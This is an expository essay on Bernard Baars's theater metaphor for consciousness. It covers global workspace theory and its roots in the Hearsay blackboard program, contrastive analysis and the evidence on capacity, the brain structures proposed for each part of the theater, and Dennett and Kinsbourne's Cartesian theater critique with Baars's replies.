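# Bernard Baars's Theater Metaphor of Consciousness

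## The book and the problem it set out to explain

In his 1997 book for general readers, *In the Theater of Consciousness*, the American psychologist Bernard Baars compared the mind to a theater. A spotlight of attention falls on one actor on a small stage, a large audience in the dark hears what the actor says, and people backstage shape the scene without appearing in it. The audience and the people backstage represent unconscious parts of the brain. Baars used the metaphor to explain global workspace theory, which he had been developing for about fifteen years. The theory holds that mental content is conscious when it becomes available to many unconscious specialized processes at once.

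Baars was born in Amsterdam in 1946 and earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of California, Los Angeles. He then taught at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, where, according to the Society for Mind Brain Sciences' *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, he studied what causes Freudian slips. He was at the Wright Institute in Berkeley from 1986 to 2000, and then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. When he started, behaviorism, which confined psychology to observable behavior, was still strong. He recalled in Scientific American's interview *On Consciousness* that psychologists around 1980 thought working directly on consciousness would end a career.

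He presented the theory at several lengths. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, gave the full technical version as a sequence of models with a glossary. Its main images are a television station and a hall of experts sharing a blackboard, and the theater is one of four traditional metaphors that Baars hoped to combine. By 1997 the theater had become the central metaphor. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the popular book *In the Theater of Consciousness*, listed it at 210 pages and described chapters such as "On Stage" and "Behind the Scenes", along with small experiments for readers to try on themselves. (A manuscript available online covers only the preface and first two chapters, and may differ from the printed text.) In the same year Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, condensed the theory into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where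 he recommends the popular book as the easiest introduction and the 1988 book for the detail.

### Where the workspace came from

The idea of a workspace comes from computer models of thinking. Baars credits it to research groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. These groups built cognitive architectures, which are proposals for how a whole mind fits together, usually written as working programs. In these architectures, a small working memory holds a few active items, and a large store of rules and memories is available to operate on them.

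Baars's theory descends directly from Hearsay, a speech-recognition program that Raj Reddy, Newell and others built at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1970s. The US defense research agency ARPA wanted a machine that could recognize 1,000 spoken words, and no single algorithm could do it. Ordinary speech has few gaps between words, and many stretches of sound fit more than one word. The programmers therefore split the job among modules that each handled one part of it, such as sounds or grammar. Every module posted its guesses to a shared memory that all the others could read, which the programmers called a blackboard, or a global workspace.

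Baars illustrates the procedure with the children's rhyme about screaming for ice cream, in which "I scream" and "ice cream" sound the same. At the start of the sentence, the vocabulary module finds both "I" and "ice" in the string of sounds. The grammar module gives "I" the higher probability because it is more likely to open a sentence. It then predicts "at" after "scream", but the next word is "you", so the module has to discard its prediction and start a new clause. When the ambiguous sound recurs after "for", the grammar requires a noun, so "ice cream" is chosen. No module could have resolved the ambiguity alone. The modules post their guesses where all of them can read them because a programmer could not have fixed in advance which module would matter at each syllable.

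Newell's group did not connect any of this with consciousness, but Baars did, in 1982 by his own account. In his theory, the brain is a collection of specialized unconscious processors that compete, singly or in coalitions, to place a content in a workspace. The winning content is then sent to all the other processors, which Baars calls the broadcast, and the person becomes conscious of it. Another Carnegie Mellon program, Harpy, soon did Hearsay's job without a blackboard. Baars compared even this to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes full attention at first, until a specialized routine takes over and the details drop out of consciousness.

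Baars calls global access, or broadcast, only a plausible necessary condition for consciousness and says that nobody yet knows which conditions are sufficient. The extended version of his theory adds five conditions, including that a content be internally consistent, that it require some adaptation from the nervous system, and that a self system have access to it.

### Consciousness as a variable

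A theory of this kind needs evidence about what consciousness adds. Scientists learn about a thing by comparing its presence with its absence, but people who try to watch their own consciousness fade lose the ability to watch. Baars therefore compares closely matched conscious and unconscious processes, a method called contrastive analysis, which treats consciousness as a variable like temperature or air pressure.

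If a person says a word silently and lets it fade, they can still recall it accurately for about ten seconds, so the brain must have kept it in some form. The word and its meaning stay the same while it goes from conscious to unconscious, so one can ask what changed. Under Baars's strict standard for laboratory use, a person counts as conscious of an event if they can say so immediately afterwards and someone else can check the report. A process counts as unconscious if there is strong evidence that it occurs but people cannot voluntarily report it even under the best conditions. Grammar is his standard example, because even professional linguists, who spend their lives studying it, cannot observe their own brains parsing a sentence.

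The two-channel task is an example of the method. A listener wears headphones that play a different stream of speech into each ear, and repeats one stream aloud, word by word, as it arrives. People get good at this, but afterwards they can report little more about the other stream than the vague quality of a voice. In 1959 the psychologist Neville Moray played the same words to the ignored ear as many as 35 times, and his listeners still could not report them, though the words were as loud as those in the other ear and the ignored ear worked normally. It also doesn't matter much which ear receives which stream. When experimenters switch the two streams rapidly from side to side, listeners go on following the same coherent stream.

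Donald Broadbent, who brought the technique into the study of attention, concluded that the brain filters out surplus input early to save processing capacity. Other results conflicted with this. Moray found that listeners could notice their own name in the ignored ear, which suggests that the brain had identified it. Donald MacKay had listeners repeat a sentence about people standing near a "bank" while the other ear received either "river" or "money". They didn't remember the word in the other ear, but it shifted which kind of bank they took the sentence to mean. If the brain analyzes ignored speech this far, the filter saves no processing capacity. Baars answers that the filter acts on the output of this analysis. Specialized systems analyze both streams, and only the conscious one goes out to the rest of the brain, much as a television newsroom reads every wire story and airs a few.

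Later work has weakened that evidence without overturning it. Only about a third of listeners notice their own name in the ignored stream. In 2001 Andrew Conway, Nelson Cowan and Michael Bunting found that 65 percent of people with low working-memory capacity noticed it, against 20 percent of those with high capacity. Wandering attention explains this pattern at least as well as unconscious recognition does. Stephen Newstead and Ian Dennis reported in 1979 that MacKay's effect disappeared when the biasing word was part of continuous speech instead of presented alone. The ignored stream therefore probably gets much less analysis than Baars supposed in 1988. The basic contrast still holds, since people cannot report words that plainly reached their ears.

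The method also has a weakness, because the repeated and ignored streams differ in more than consciousness. The listener also attends to the repeated stream and speaks it aloud, and either of these might produce a difference that the experimenter attributes to consciousness. Baars conceded in 1988 that a contrast might not be minimal and hoped that many imperfect pairs would constrain a theory better than one. Using many pairs helps only if they have different flaws. Jaan Aru and colleagues argued in 2012 that such comparisons regularly pick up the preconditions and after-effects of a conscious experience along with the experience itself, and experimenters have since worked hard to separate them.

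### A narrow channel in a large brain

When Baars compared conscious and unconscious processes, he noticed that conscious capacity is very small. People can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, such as digits or words, if they can rehearse them, and about four if they cannot. They can follow only one story or ball game at a time. Doing two tasks at once that both need conscious control makes people worse at each, even when the tasks have nothing else in common.

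The traditional limit of seven counts chunks, items that memory already treats as units. Baars gives the example of a 24-digit string that nobody could remember after one hearing unless they noticed that, read backwards, it consists of six familiar years. A lower figure has since gained support. Cowan's 2001 review put the basic capacity at about four chunks and attributed the traditional seven largely to rehearsal and grouping. The lower limit makes the puzzle slightly harder to solve.

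Baars contrasted this conscious capacity of four items with the size of the brain, which he put at 100 billion neurons, 55 billion of them in the cortex, nearly all working at the same time and outside awareness. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion, with only some 16 billion in the cortex, but the correction barely reduces the mismatch. Why would evolution produce such a large organ with such a small conscious capacity? Baars thought that citing a physiological limit only postponed the question, because physiological mechanisms also evolve to do something.

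Baars looked for an answer in what the small conscious part can reach, such as vocabulary. He estimates that an educated English speaker knows about 100,000 words and understands any of them at once in a sensible sentence. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000, but they counted all the inflected forms of a word as one, which accounts for part of the gap. By either estimate, a reader who glances at a word retrieves its meaning from a very large store, and the search is unconscious. Context directs the search, so the reader understands "set" differently after "tennis" than after "tools" without going through the alternatives.

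Baars added that nobody had shown the brain combining two separate words when the person was unaware of both. Asael Sklar and colleagues challenged this in 2012 with an experiment in which viewers seemed to respond to the combined meaning of phrases they were not aware of seeing. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues then ran ten larger studies, published in 2018, and found no sign of the effect, so Baars's claim has held up well on this point.

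The picture-memory evidence is more striking, but Baars overstated it. Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each over several days. When later shown an old picture beside a new one, they chose the old one about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the score implies memory for about 66 percent of the pictures, or some 6,600. Baars writes that people can learn to recognize all 10,000 this way without trying to memorize any, but even 6,600 is an enormous number to acquire just by looking. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues found that the memories can also be detailed. After seeing 2,500 objects for three seconds each, people could usually tell the exact object they had seen from the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open instead of shut.

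Baars's oddest case is the control of a single motor unit, which is one nerve cell in the spinal cord together with the muscle fibers it drives. Nobody can feel such a cell fire. But if an experimenter picks up its electrical activity and plays it through headphones as clicks, people learn to control it within half an hour, and some have produced drumrolls on it. They hear the result but cannot say how they produce it, and unconscious systems do the rest. In 2022, Mario Bräcklein and colleagues gave seven people live feedback from pairs of motor units in one shin muscle. The subjects learned to hit the targets, but mostly by exploiting the way the cells switch off after a shared command, and rarely by sending each cell a separate command. So the control is real, but it seems less selective than "access to any neuron" suggests.

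These cases all show that conscious input is enough to activate a large unconscious system, but not that it is necessary. Showing that requires a comparison with a matched unconscious condition. The evidence from such comparisons is good for combining words but much thinner for motor units, where Baars could only point out that no one had shown that unconscious feedback does the same.

Baars's answer to the puzzle is that the narrow channel comes in exchange for wide access. A new problem may call for knowledge from anywhere in the brain, and there is no way to tell beforehand where that knowledge is. The safest course is to send the problem everywhere and let whichever specialists can use it respond, as a fire alarm sounds in every room because nobody knows who will need to act. Baars argues that this arrangement also makes the channel narrow. Any processor that holds contrary information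 can oppose a message sent to all of them, so only a consistent message can stay in the workspace for long, and messages that cannot be combined have to take turns. This gives a reason for a limit, but not for a limit of four items rather than forty. In the interview with Scientific American, Baars called the mismatch a paradox because he did not know the answer, and described his theory as an effort to make some sense of it. A theater has the same proportions, with little room on the stage and many seats for the audience.

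## What each part of the theater stands for

### The stage, the spotlight and the actors

The stage stands for working memory, the small store in which people talk to themselves and picture scenes. Baars asks readers to stop their inner speech for ten seconds, though he can manage only about five himself. He then asks them to think through a trip with a stop at the supermarket, which is hard to do without picturing the places along the way.

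Most of the stage is dark at any moment. Someone keeping a phone number in mind is conscious only of the digits they are rehearsing right then, though the rest are easy to recall. The French historian Hippolyte Taine had described a similar theater in the nineteenth century, with one actor on a narrow lit strip at the front and a crowd moving about unseen on the deep stage behind. Baars put most of the unconscious crowd in the seats and backstage instead.

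Baars also thought that an item apparently has to be conscious when it enters working memory, when a person manipulates it there, and when it leaves. In 2011 David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto challenged the claim about entering. They showed people a striped patch so briefly that they often reported seeing nothing, then asked whether a second patch, shown seconds later, was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from the first. People did better than chance even on trials where they reported seeing nothing. Critics reply that the participants may have made a conscious guess about the first patch and remembered the guess, so the question is still open.

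The spotlight stands for selective attention, which Baars distinguishes from consciousness. Attention selects an item, and the person becomes conscious of it as a result. A person holding several numbers in mind can move from one to another at will, and in the imagined supermarket they can turn from the apples to the soap. The contents of the store stay the same while the bright spot moves. The spot can also move involuntarily, as when a pain interrupts a train of thought.

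Some of the good evidence that attention and consciousness are separate is awkward for the metaphor. In 1999 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz tested a man, GY, who had lost conscious vision in half of his visual field through brain damage but could still respond to some things there. When a cue told him where in the blind area a target would probably appear, he responded faster to targets at that place, though he did not see them. Attention therefore improved his processing of targets that stayed unconscious, whereas the spotlight in Baars's theater is supposed to make things conscious. Baars could reply that the targets were not on the stage, because he counts the brain area GY had lost as an essential part of the visual stage. But then the spotlight can fall on things that are not on the stage, which the metaphor doesn't provide for.

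Around the bright spot Baars places a fringe of vaguely conscious events, an idea that goes back to William James and that the psychologist Bruce Mangan had revived. The usual example is the feeling of knowing a name that one cannot recall, while still rejecting wrong suggestions at once. J. T. Hart showed in 1965 that such feelings carry real information. He asked people general-knowledge questions, and when they could not answer one, he asked whether they felt they knew the answer. They later picked the right answer from a list more often when they had said yes. The fringe fits poorly with Baars's laboratory standard of accurate report, because people can report the feeling accurately but not what it is about.

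The actors are the sensations, images and thoughts that compete for the bright spot. Publishers Weekly suggested a quick way to notice this competition by rereading its review while keeping the numbers 8, 25 and 47 in mind. Baars expects actors that need more conscious involvement to compete harder, so a practiced routine should interfere less than a new one. He concedes that the image of an actor is too simple. A person can be conscious of a single star on a dark night or a ball game in a crowded stadium, and the metaphor doesn't define how much counts as one actor.

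### The people backstage

A context is an unconscious system that shapes what appears in the bright spot. Baars's main example is the word "set", which reads differently after "tennis" than after "tools". He prints ten such pairs, including "sun: set" and "jet: set". Each time, one meaning comes to mind without the reader feeling that they chose it. The reader is conscious of "tennis" when they read it, and a moment later it shapes how they understand "set" from backstage. Baars compares such words to the witches in *Macbeth*, who announce changed circumstances and so affect how the audience understands the next scene.

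The brain looks up some of a word's meanings even when they don't fit the context. In 1979 David Swinney had people listen to sentences in which "bugs" plainly meant insects. Right after the word, they recognized both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word, but a few syllables later they were faster only for "ant". In this case, the brain used context to discard a meaning it had already retrieved unconsciously.

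Other contexts were in place long before the last word. Viewers assume, without being aware of it, that light comes from above, so a flat disc that is brighter at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. Baars mentions that lighting a familiar face from below can make it unrecognizable. Experience can change this assumption. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst showed this in 2004 by letting people touch shapes that looked as if the light came from a different direction. Afterwards, their judgments of other shaded shapes shifted to match.

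Baars extends the idea to beliefs. He says that people talk as if the mind were in charge when asked about their freedom of action. When asked why a physical aspirin helps a mental headache, they become dualists, who hold that mind and body are separate things that interact. College students asked about neurons will probably agree that the mind is nothing but neurons. Baars thinks a cluster of mostly unconscious beliefs lies behind each answer. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment for it, and people may never have worked out a consistent view.

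The director stands for executive functions, such as deciding to rehearse a phone number or to stop and do something else. Baars notes that damage to the frontal cortex makes people worse at guiding their actions by long-term goals. He places the director backstage because people have little access to the reasons for what they do and often guess wrong. In a 1977 example from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they picked the far-right pair about four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

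### The audience, and what reaches it

The audience stands for the brain's unconscious specialists, including memories, vocabulary, grammar and automatic skills. Baars asks readers to look at the word "infundibulum" without hearing it in their inner speech. Most people cannot, because seeing the word is enough to trigger a routine that turns print into sound. He also places learning in the audience. A child has to listen consciously to many sentences to learn a language, but learns which words are nouns without needing to be told or consciously working it out.

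In the popular book, audience members can applaud an actor, form coalitions, and deal with one another without using the stage. Baars had made the last point in 1988 with the image of a community that has a television station. People there handle routine business among themselves, and only a new problem that needs many specialists has to go on the air. These additions make the theory more believable but weaken the comparison to a theater. An audience whose members strike deals and take the stage themselves is closer to a town meeting, or to the hall of experts that Baars described in 1988.

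Baars says perhaps the most important feature of the theater is that it combines convergence with divergence. Playwrights, coaches, scene designers and the director all influence a single line. Once the actor speaks it, the line is broadcast globally but "interpreted locally", as Baars puts it, so each listener makes something different of it. The same conscious sentence might give one specialist a grammatical structure to analyze, another a memory to store and a third a reason for alarm. The director and the playwright also hear it and use it to prepare what comes next.

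This feature let Baars reconcile two lines of research. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade found that people quickly spot a red letter among green ones, however many there are, but take longer with each added letter when they must find a particular combination of color and shape. They concluded that joining features requires attention. David Navon and Daniel Gopher, by contrast, treated attention as a way of getting access to the mind's many processing resources. In the theater, the bottleneck that Treisman and Gelade described occurs on the way to the stage, and the wide access that Navon and Gopher described occurs on the way out.

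### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a listener to name a plant-eating dinosaur. Before the listener becomes conscious of the question, unconscious systems have analyzed its sounds and grammar, and the conversation so far has led the listener to expect a question. The spotlight turns to the speaker's voice, and the question appears in the bright spot.

The broadcast then carries the question to the whole audience of specialists. Most have nothing to contribute, but memory for animals responds, and perhaps also the memory of a museum visit or a film. The listener notices only a short pause, possibly with a feeling in the fringe that the answer is coming. The question need not stay in the bright spot during the pause, because the intention to answer it now acts as a context that guides the search.

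"Tyrannosaurus" may come to mind first. Once it is conscious, it too goes out to the audience, where some specialist has stored the fact that the animal ate meat, and the listener rejects it. Then "Triceratops" comes to mind, and nothing rules it out. The director lets the answer go ahead, and speech routines move the tongue and lips in ways the listener could not describe.

Baars calls this pattern a conscious-unconscious-conscious triad. He finds it when people answer everyday questions, such as what their mother's maiden name is or what 20 times 13 equals, and when a mathematician puts a problem aside and later sees the solution. The multiplication is less simple than he suggests, because many adults reach 260 through a step they could report, such as doubling 13 and adding a zero. For them, the triad probably occurs more than once.

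The example shows how the parts are meant to work together, but it is weak evidence for a broadcast to the whole brain. A brain that sent the question only to its memory for animals and words would produce the same pause and answer. Baars's fire-alarm argument for sending the message everywhere is more convincing when the problem is unfamiliar than when it is a quiz question.

### Where the parts might be in the brain

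Baars (1997), in *Metaphors of Consciousness and Attention in the Brain*, proposed testable hypotheses about which brain structures might perform the function of each part of the theater.

| Part of the theater | Proposed brain structures |
|---|---|
| Stage | Sensory areas of the cortex, with frontal areas for ideas and voluntary effort |
| Spotlight | The thalamus, under the control of frontal cortex and of pain and emotion systems |
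| Broadcast | Fiber bundles from sensory cortex to the front of the brain and to structures below the cortex |
| Audience | Hippocampus (personal memories), speech areas (vocabulary), basal ganglia and cerebellum (automatic actions), amygdala (facial expressions) |
| Contexts | The upper visual pathway, which supplies a spatial framework for what a person sees |
| Director | Prefrontal cortex, including a "narrative interpreter" in the left hemisphere |

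Of the theater's parts, the spotlight has the most developed proposal for a brain mechanism, which Francis Crick published in 1984. The thalamus, near the middle of the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex. A thin layer of its cells, called the reticular nucleus, inhibits the rest of the thalamus. Crick suggested that these cells help to run a searchlight, which would find an active region of the brain, strengthen the signals going to it, then switch off and move to another. He derived four testable hypotheses from the idea. Baars argued that a searchlight also needs someone to steer it and an audience to see what it lights up, so Crick's metaphor already implied the rest of the theater.

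Later experiments gave the searchlight some support. Kerry McAlonan, James Cavanaugh and Robert Wurtz recorded from monkeys in 2008 and found that when the animals attended to a visual stimulus, reticular cells responded less and visual relay cells responded more. In 2015 Ralf Wimmer and colleagues trained mice to switch attention between a light and a sound, and found that the prefrontal cortex influenced the choice through the reticular nucleus. This is close to the control Baars had proposed. Both experiments concern attention, but neither tested whether the selected signal became conscious.

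The stage is harder to locate, because each sense has its own area of cortex. Baars therefore allows for five or more stages, with a spotlight that can switch between them in steps of about a tenth of a second. Each stage broadcasts to the audience when the light reaches it. *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory* (Baars, 1997) adds that the senses may inhibit one another during these steps. Baars had noted in 1988 that simultaneous signals in two senses sometimes fuse into a single experience. It is not obvious how a spotlight that visits one stage at a time would produce that.

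For vision, Baars could point to newly published recordings by David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis. The researchers showed a different picture to each of a monkey's eyes, which makes the animal see first one and then the other, though neither picture changes. In the areas of the temporal lobe that respond to whole objects, about 90 percent of the visual cells changed their activity with the picture the monkey was seeing. This makes the temporal lobe a good candidate for part of the visual stage, though the cells might instead belong to an audience that receives the result.

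Baars used evidence from brain damage to argue for treating contexts separately from contents. People who lose part of the system that produces visual contents, such as color, generally notice that something is missing. But people with damage to the right parietal lobe may ignore the left side of space and insist that nothing is wrong. Baars suggests that without the spatial framework, they no longer know what to expect. A loss of contents can also go unnoticed, as in Anton syndrome, where people whose visual cortex no longer works deny that they are blind.

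### How seriously to take the image

Baars calls the theater scaffolding to be discarded later, and says in the popular book that he will not treat it as a theory. He writes in the journal article that metaphors are always partly wrong, and that people should walk away from this one if it misleads. He defends using a metaphor by pointing to William Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump, the clockwork solar system, and Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom as a small planetary system.

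Of these precedents, Harvey's was literally true. The heart is a pump, and he could calculate that it moves more blood in half an hour than the body contains. Rutherford's picture of electrons traveling around the nucleus like planets was wrong, and physicists gave it up within a couple of decades. Baars does not expect to find tiny theaters in the brain, so his metaphor can at best resemble Rutherford's. Its value depends on whether it leads to experiments that people would not otherwise have done, as Crick's searchlight did.

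In 1988 Baars called his own theory "a modern version of the Theater Hypothesis," and by 1997 he was making the broader claim that all unified models of the mind are theater metaphors. His evidence is that the cognitive architectures of Newell, Simon and John Anderson share a layout. The similarity is real, and it is informative because these researchers were modeling chess and arithmetic and had no interest in consciousness.

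But an ordinary office computer also has a small active store and a large passive one, and Baars finds the same basic features in classrooms, armies and bureaucracies. If "theater" means only that, it is no surprise that every model is one. The claim becomes informative if a theater must also broadcast its contents to the whole audience, but then it is no longer true of every account of consciousness. In a 2011 preface to the technical book, Baars himself names two dissenters, Semir Zeki and Victor Lamme, whose accounts don't require such a broadcast. Zeki holds that separate visual areas can each produce a consciousness of their own, and Lamme holds that signals looping back within sensory cortex are enough.

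Reviewers mostly found the image clear but disagreed about how much it explained. Publishers Weekly thought the metaphors and small experiments made recent science "clear, comprehensible and cogent". In *Playing to the gallery?* (Times Higher Education, 1997), the Oxford pharmacologist Susan Greenfield agreed that the theater gave a clear framework but asked how an audience could be unconscious. She also objected that Baars said little about damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is central to working memory, and judged the book too abstract to guide detailed models of the brain. Baars's paper on brain candidates partly answers that complaint, though most readers of the popular book would not have seen it.

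McCall (2008), in *A review of In the Theater of Consciousness*, was warmer, and praised the metaphor for conveying a lot of information simply. He wanted more about the thalamic and brainstem systems that regulate arousal, and thought Baars had not fully dealt with the subjective side of consciousness. The metaphor itself leaves out arousal, since it has a spotlight to choose between actors but no part that corresponds to the difference between being awake and asleep.

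## Dennett's Cartesian theater objection and Baars's reply

The best-known objection to putting a theater in the mind is older than Baars's popular book. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and he and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne developed it for scientists in *Time and the observer* (1992). They started with René Descartes, who thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain, before an immaterial mind could become aware of them. Few scientists still believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that many still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. They called this place the Cartesian theater, and the belief in it Cartesian materialism.

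### The argument against a finish line

Their argument begins with the way the brain analyzes a scene. One circuit detects that something has appeared, and others determine its shape, color, movement and identity, each at its own time and in its own place. Once a circuit has detected that a spot is moving from left to right, other parts of the brain can use the result directly. No central observer has to analyze the spot again, and anyone who proposes such an observer has to explain how it works.

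The brain also doesn't have to register events in the order the person experiences them. The comparison is with the British Empire at the end of the War of 1812. British soldiers died at New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium signed a truce. If news of the battle had reached the British commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40, he would have heard of them in the wrong order, but he could have told from the dates on the letters which came first. The brain probably doesn't date its signals, but it could line them up by their content, as a film editor matches a soundtrack to the pictures.

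If contents became conscious by crossing a line somewhere in the brain, a person would experience them in the order they crossed it. Dennett's 1991 book defines Cartesian materialism as belief in such a "crucial finish line or boundary somewhere in the brain". But different lines can give different orders. Ernst Pöppel found that people react to a sound 30 to 40 milliseconds faster than to a light, about the time sound takes to travel ten meters. He inferred that a flash and a bang ten meters away become available to the brain's central processes at the same time. But he was timing button presses. A line inside the brain might put the flash first or the bang first, and nothing in the anatomy shows which line contents must cross to become conscious.

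A defender of the Cartesian theater could answer that the finish line exists even if nobody has found it. Dennett and Kinsbourne therefore needed a case in which no possible evidence could locate the line, and they thought an illusion called color phi was one.

### Color phi

When two spots of light flash one after the other a short distance apart, people see a single spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colors. Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported in 1976 that people see a red spot move toward the position of the green one and abruptly turn green about halfway. Viewers could place a pointer where they saw the color change. But the green spot came on 200 milliseconds after the red one, so the brain had no information about the second color before then.

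So the brain must make up the movement after the green flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways this could happen. In the "Stalinesque" account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot, waits for the green one, inserts the missing movement, and only then makes the edited sequence conscious. In the "Orwellian" account, named after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person is briefly conscious of a red spot and then a green one, with no movement between them. A fraction of a second later, the brain rewrites the memory, and the person sincerely reports a movement they never saw.

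Timing a button press wouldn't decide between these accounts. Suppose experimenters told people to press a button as soon as they saw red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. That leaves no room for a delay of 200 milliseconds, which seems to favor the Orwellian account. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain started the button press unconsciously, before the person saw anything. Brain recordings wouldn't settle it either, because both accounts put the false movement at the same point in the chain of causes and disagree only about whether the person was already conscious by then. The person can't settle it, since a false experience and an instantly falsified memory would seem the same to them. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "a difference that makes no difference" and concluded that no fact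 fixes the moment when the red spot became conscious.

Some people doubt the illusion itself. In the blog post *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, Eric Thomson reports that when he tried a demonstration, he saw a red dot and then a green one, with a sense of movement. He judged that the color must have changed but did not see it change. In the discussion below the post, Arnold Trehub suggests that Kolers's subjects may have pointed to the middle because it was a safe guess.

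The "cutaneous rabbit", a related illusion on the skin, is harder to dismiss. A device taps a person five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, and the person feels evenly spaced hops up the arm. Without the later taps, the person feels all of the first five at the wrist. In 2006 Felix Blankenburg and colleagues found that an illusory tap activates the part of the touch cortex that corresponds to where the person feels it, so people are probably not just guessing. However, these brain scans are too slow to show whether the tap's location changed before or after the person experienced it.

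Even people who accept the illusions may reject the conclusion. Several commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, which means treating a fact that nobody can check as no fact at all. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) replied by asking exactly when the British Empire learned of the truce. Historians could list when each official heard, all between December 24, 1814 and mid-January 1815, but there is nothing more to find out, because the Empire consisted only of its people and institutions.

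The comparison works only if no single official's knowledge counts as the Empire's. If the Empire by definition knew whatever the king knew, the question of when it learned something would have an exact answer. One commentator argued similarly that scientists might still discover a property of the brain that all conscious contents share and that begins at a definite time. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that nobody could give a reason for choosing such a property as the mark of consciousness, apart from its effects on memory, speech and behavior. Those effects occur at different times, so they don't identify a single moment when a content becomes conscious.

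### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that there is no place where it all comes together covers three separate claims. The first is anatomical, that the brain has no single point where everything converges. The second is that there is no finish line in space, meaning no boundary that a content must cross to become conscious, however large the region inside it. The third is that there is no finish line in time, meaning no exact moment when a content goes from unconscious to conscious.

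The anatomical claim is less certain than its popularity suggests. Thomson lists several places where signals from the different senses may converge, including the basal ganglia and the reticular nucleus of the thalamus, the layer of cells in Crick's searchlight hypothesis. But a brain could have many such places without any of them being a finish line. Thomson reports that Dennett agreed in correspondence that the functional claim was the important one.

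Color phi bears only on timing over a few hundred milliseconds. For longer periods, Dennett and Kinsbourne accept the ordinary distinction between a false experience and a false memory. They would agree, for example, that someone whose memory of a woman in a hat at Sunday's party was implanted on Monday had not seen her on Sunday.

### Baars's answers

Baars first replied in 1992, in a commentary with Michael Fehling published alongside the original article. They argued that consciousness involves central as well as distributed processes, and asked how else to explain why experience is coherent and comes one thing at a time. Dennett and Kinsbourne answered that the brain's many small judgments affect one another and the ones that don't fit drop out, so no central judge is needed.

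They said they disagreed with Baars and Fehling only about treating the workspace as a system that every item is either inside or outside. They preferred to say that the brain can perform only a limited number of certain feats at once, and that in performing them it sets up something like a global workspace. Conscious and unconscious would then be two ends of a scale. This disagreement is much milder than the phrase "Cartesian theater" suggests. Baars's method of contrastive analysis could survive it, because it needs only clear cases at each end, not a sharp line between them.

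Baars's replies in 1997 were mostly about the idea that consciousness converges on a single point. In a footnote to the preface of his popular book, he calls the Cartesian theater a fallacy found in no current model. In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he agrees with Dennett and Kinsbourne that a single point "makes no sense", and adds that movie theaters don't converge on a point either. These replies don't fully answer Dennett and Kinsbourne, who had said that people who openly reject the Cartesian theater still rely on it, so the fact that nobody endorses it is no defense.

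In his article on metaphors in the brain, Baars goes further and suggests that the monkey's temporal lobe may after all be a place where conscious visual information comes together. He cites Sheinberg and Logothetis's recordings, in which nearly all the visual cells there followed the picture the animal saw. In earlier work from Logothetis's group, only about a fifth of cells in the first visual areas did this, and about two fifths in V4, an intermediate area. The recordings are good evidence for convergence in vision, but the proportion of such cells rises gradually from one area to the next, which makes it hard to say where a finish line would be.

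The lateral prefrontal cortex is another candidate besides the temporal lobe. In 2012 Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues used a related method in monkeys and found that most of the cells they studied there followed what the animal saw. In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) count this among the best evidence for workspace theory. The finding suggests that both regions carry information about a conscious picture, but doesn't show that the picture becomes conscious in either.

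### Whether the spotlight draws a line

Baars's reply removes the single point, but his spotlight still seems to imply a finish line between unconscious and conscious events. Baars writes that "only events in the bright spot on stage are strictly conscious". An item is either in the light or out of it, and the vaguely conscious fringe around the bright spot blurs this boundary without removing it. If the light also moves between the senses in steps of about a tenth of a second, it should be possible to say in which step something became conscious.

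In the color phi illusion, a red spot followed by a green one looks like a single moving spot. Baars's theater metaphor fits both the Stalinesque and the Orwellian accounts of this illusion and offers no way to choose between them. In the Stalinesque account, people backstage add the movement before the spotlight comes on. In the Orwellian account, the actor plays a red spot and then a green one, but the audience, which includes memory, stores a moving spot.

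The psychologist Susan Blackmore is one of the firmest defenders of Dennett's position. Blackmore (2024) describes Cartesian materialists as people who claim to have rejected dualism but keep "an audience of one", a self that watches the show and gives instructions. Baars's audience instead consists of many unconscious specialists. Her criticism of other researchers in *Conscious vision and the perils of Cartesian materialism* applies more closely to Baars. She rejects the assumptions that consciousness happens at a particular moment and that it has functions distinct from those of the brain processes it depends on. Baars's moving spotlight implies such a moment. He also lists nine functions of consciousness, including detecting errors and setting priorities, though he could reply that these are functions of a brain process.

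Other theorists thought that a single stream of consciousness did not need a theater. Velmans (1992), in *Is Consciousness Integrated?*, names Baars among those who think the brain combines information into one conscious stream, and notes that some of them allow the processes behind it to be widely distributed. Dennett and Kinsbourne agreed that the brain usually arrives at a fairly integrated version of events, but they rejected any attempt to mark the point at which this version becomes the conscious one.

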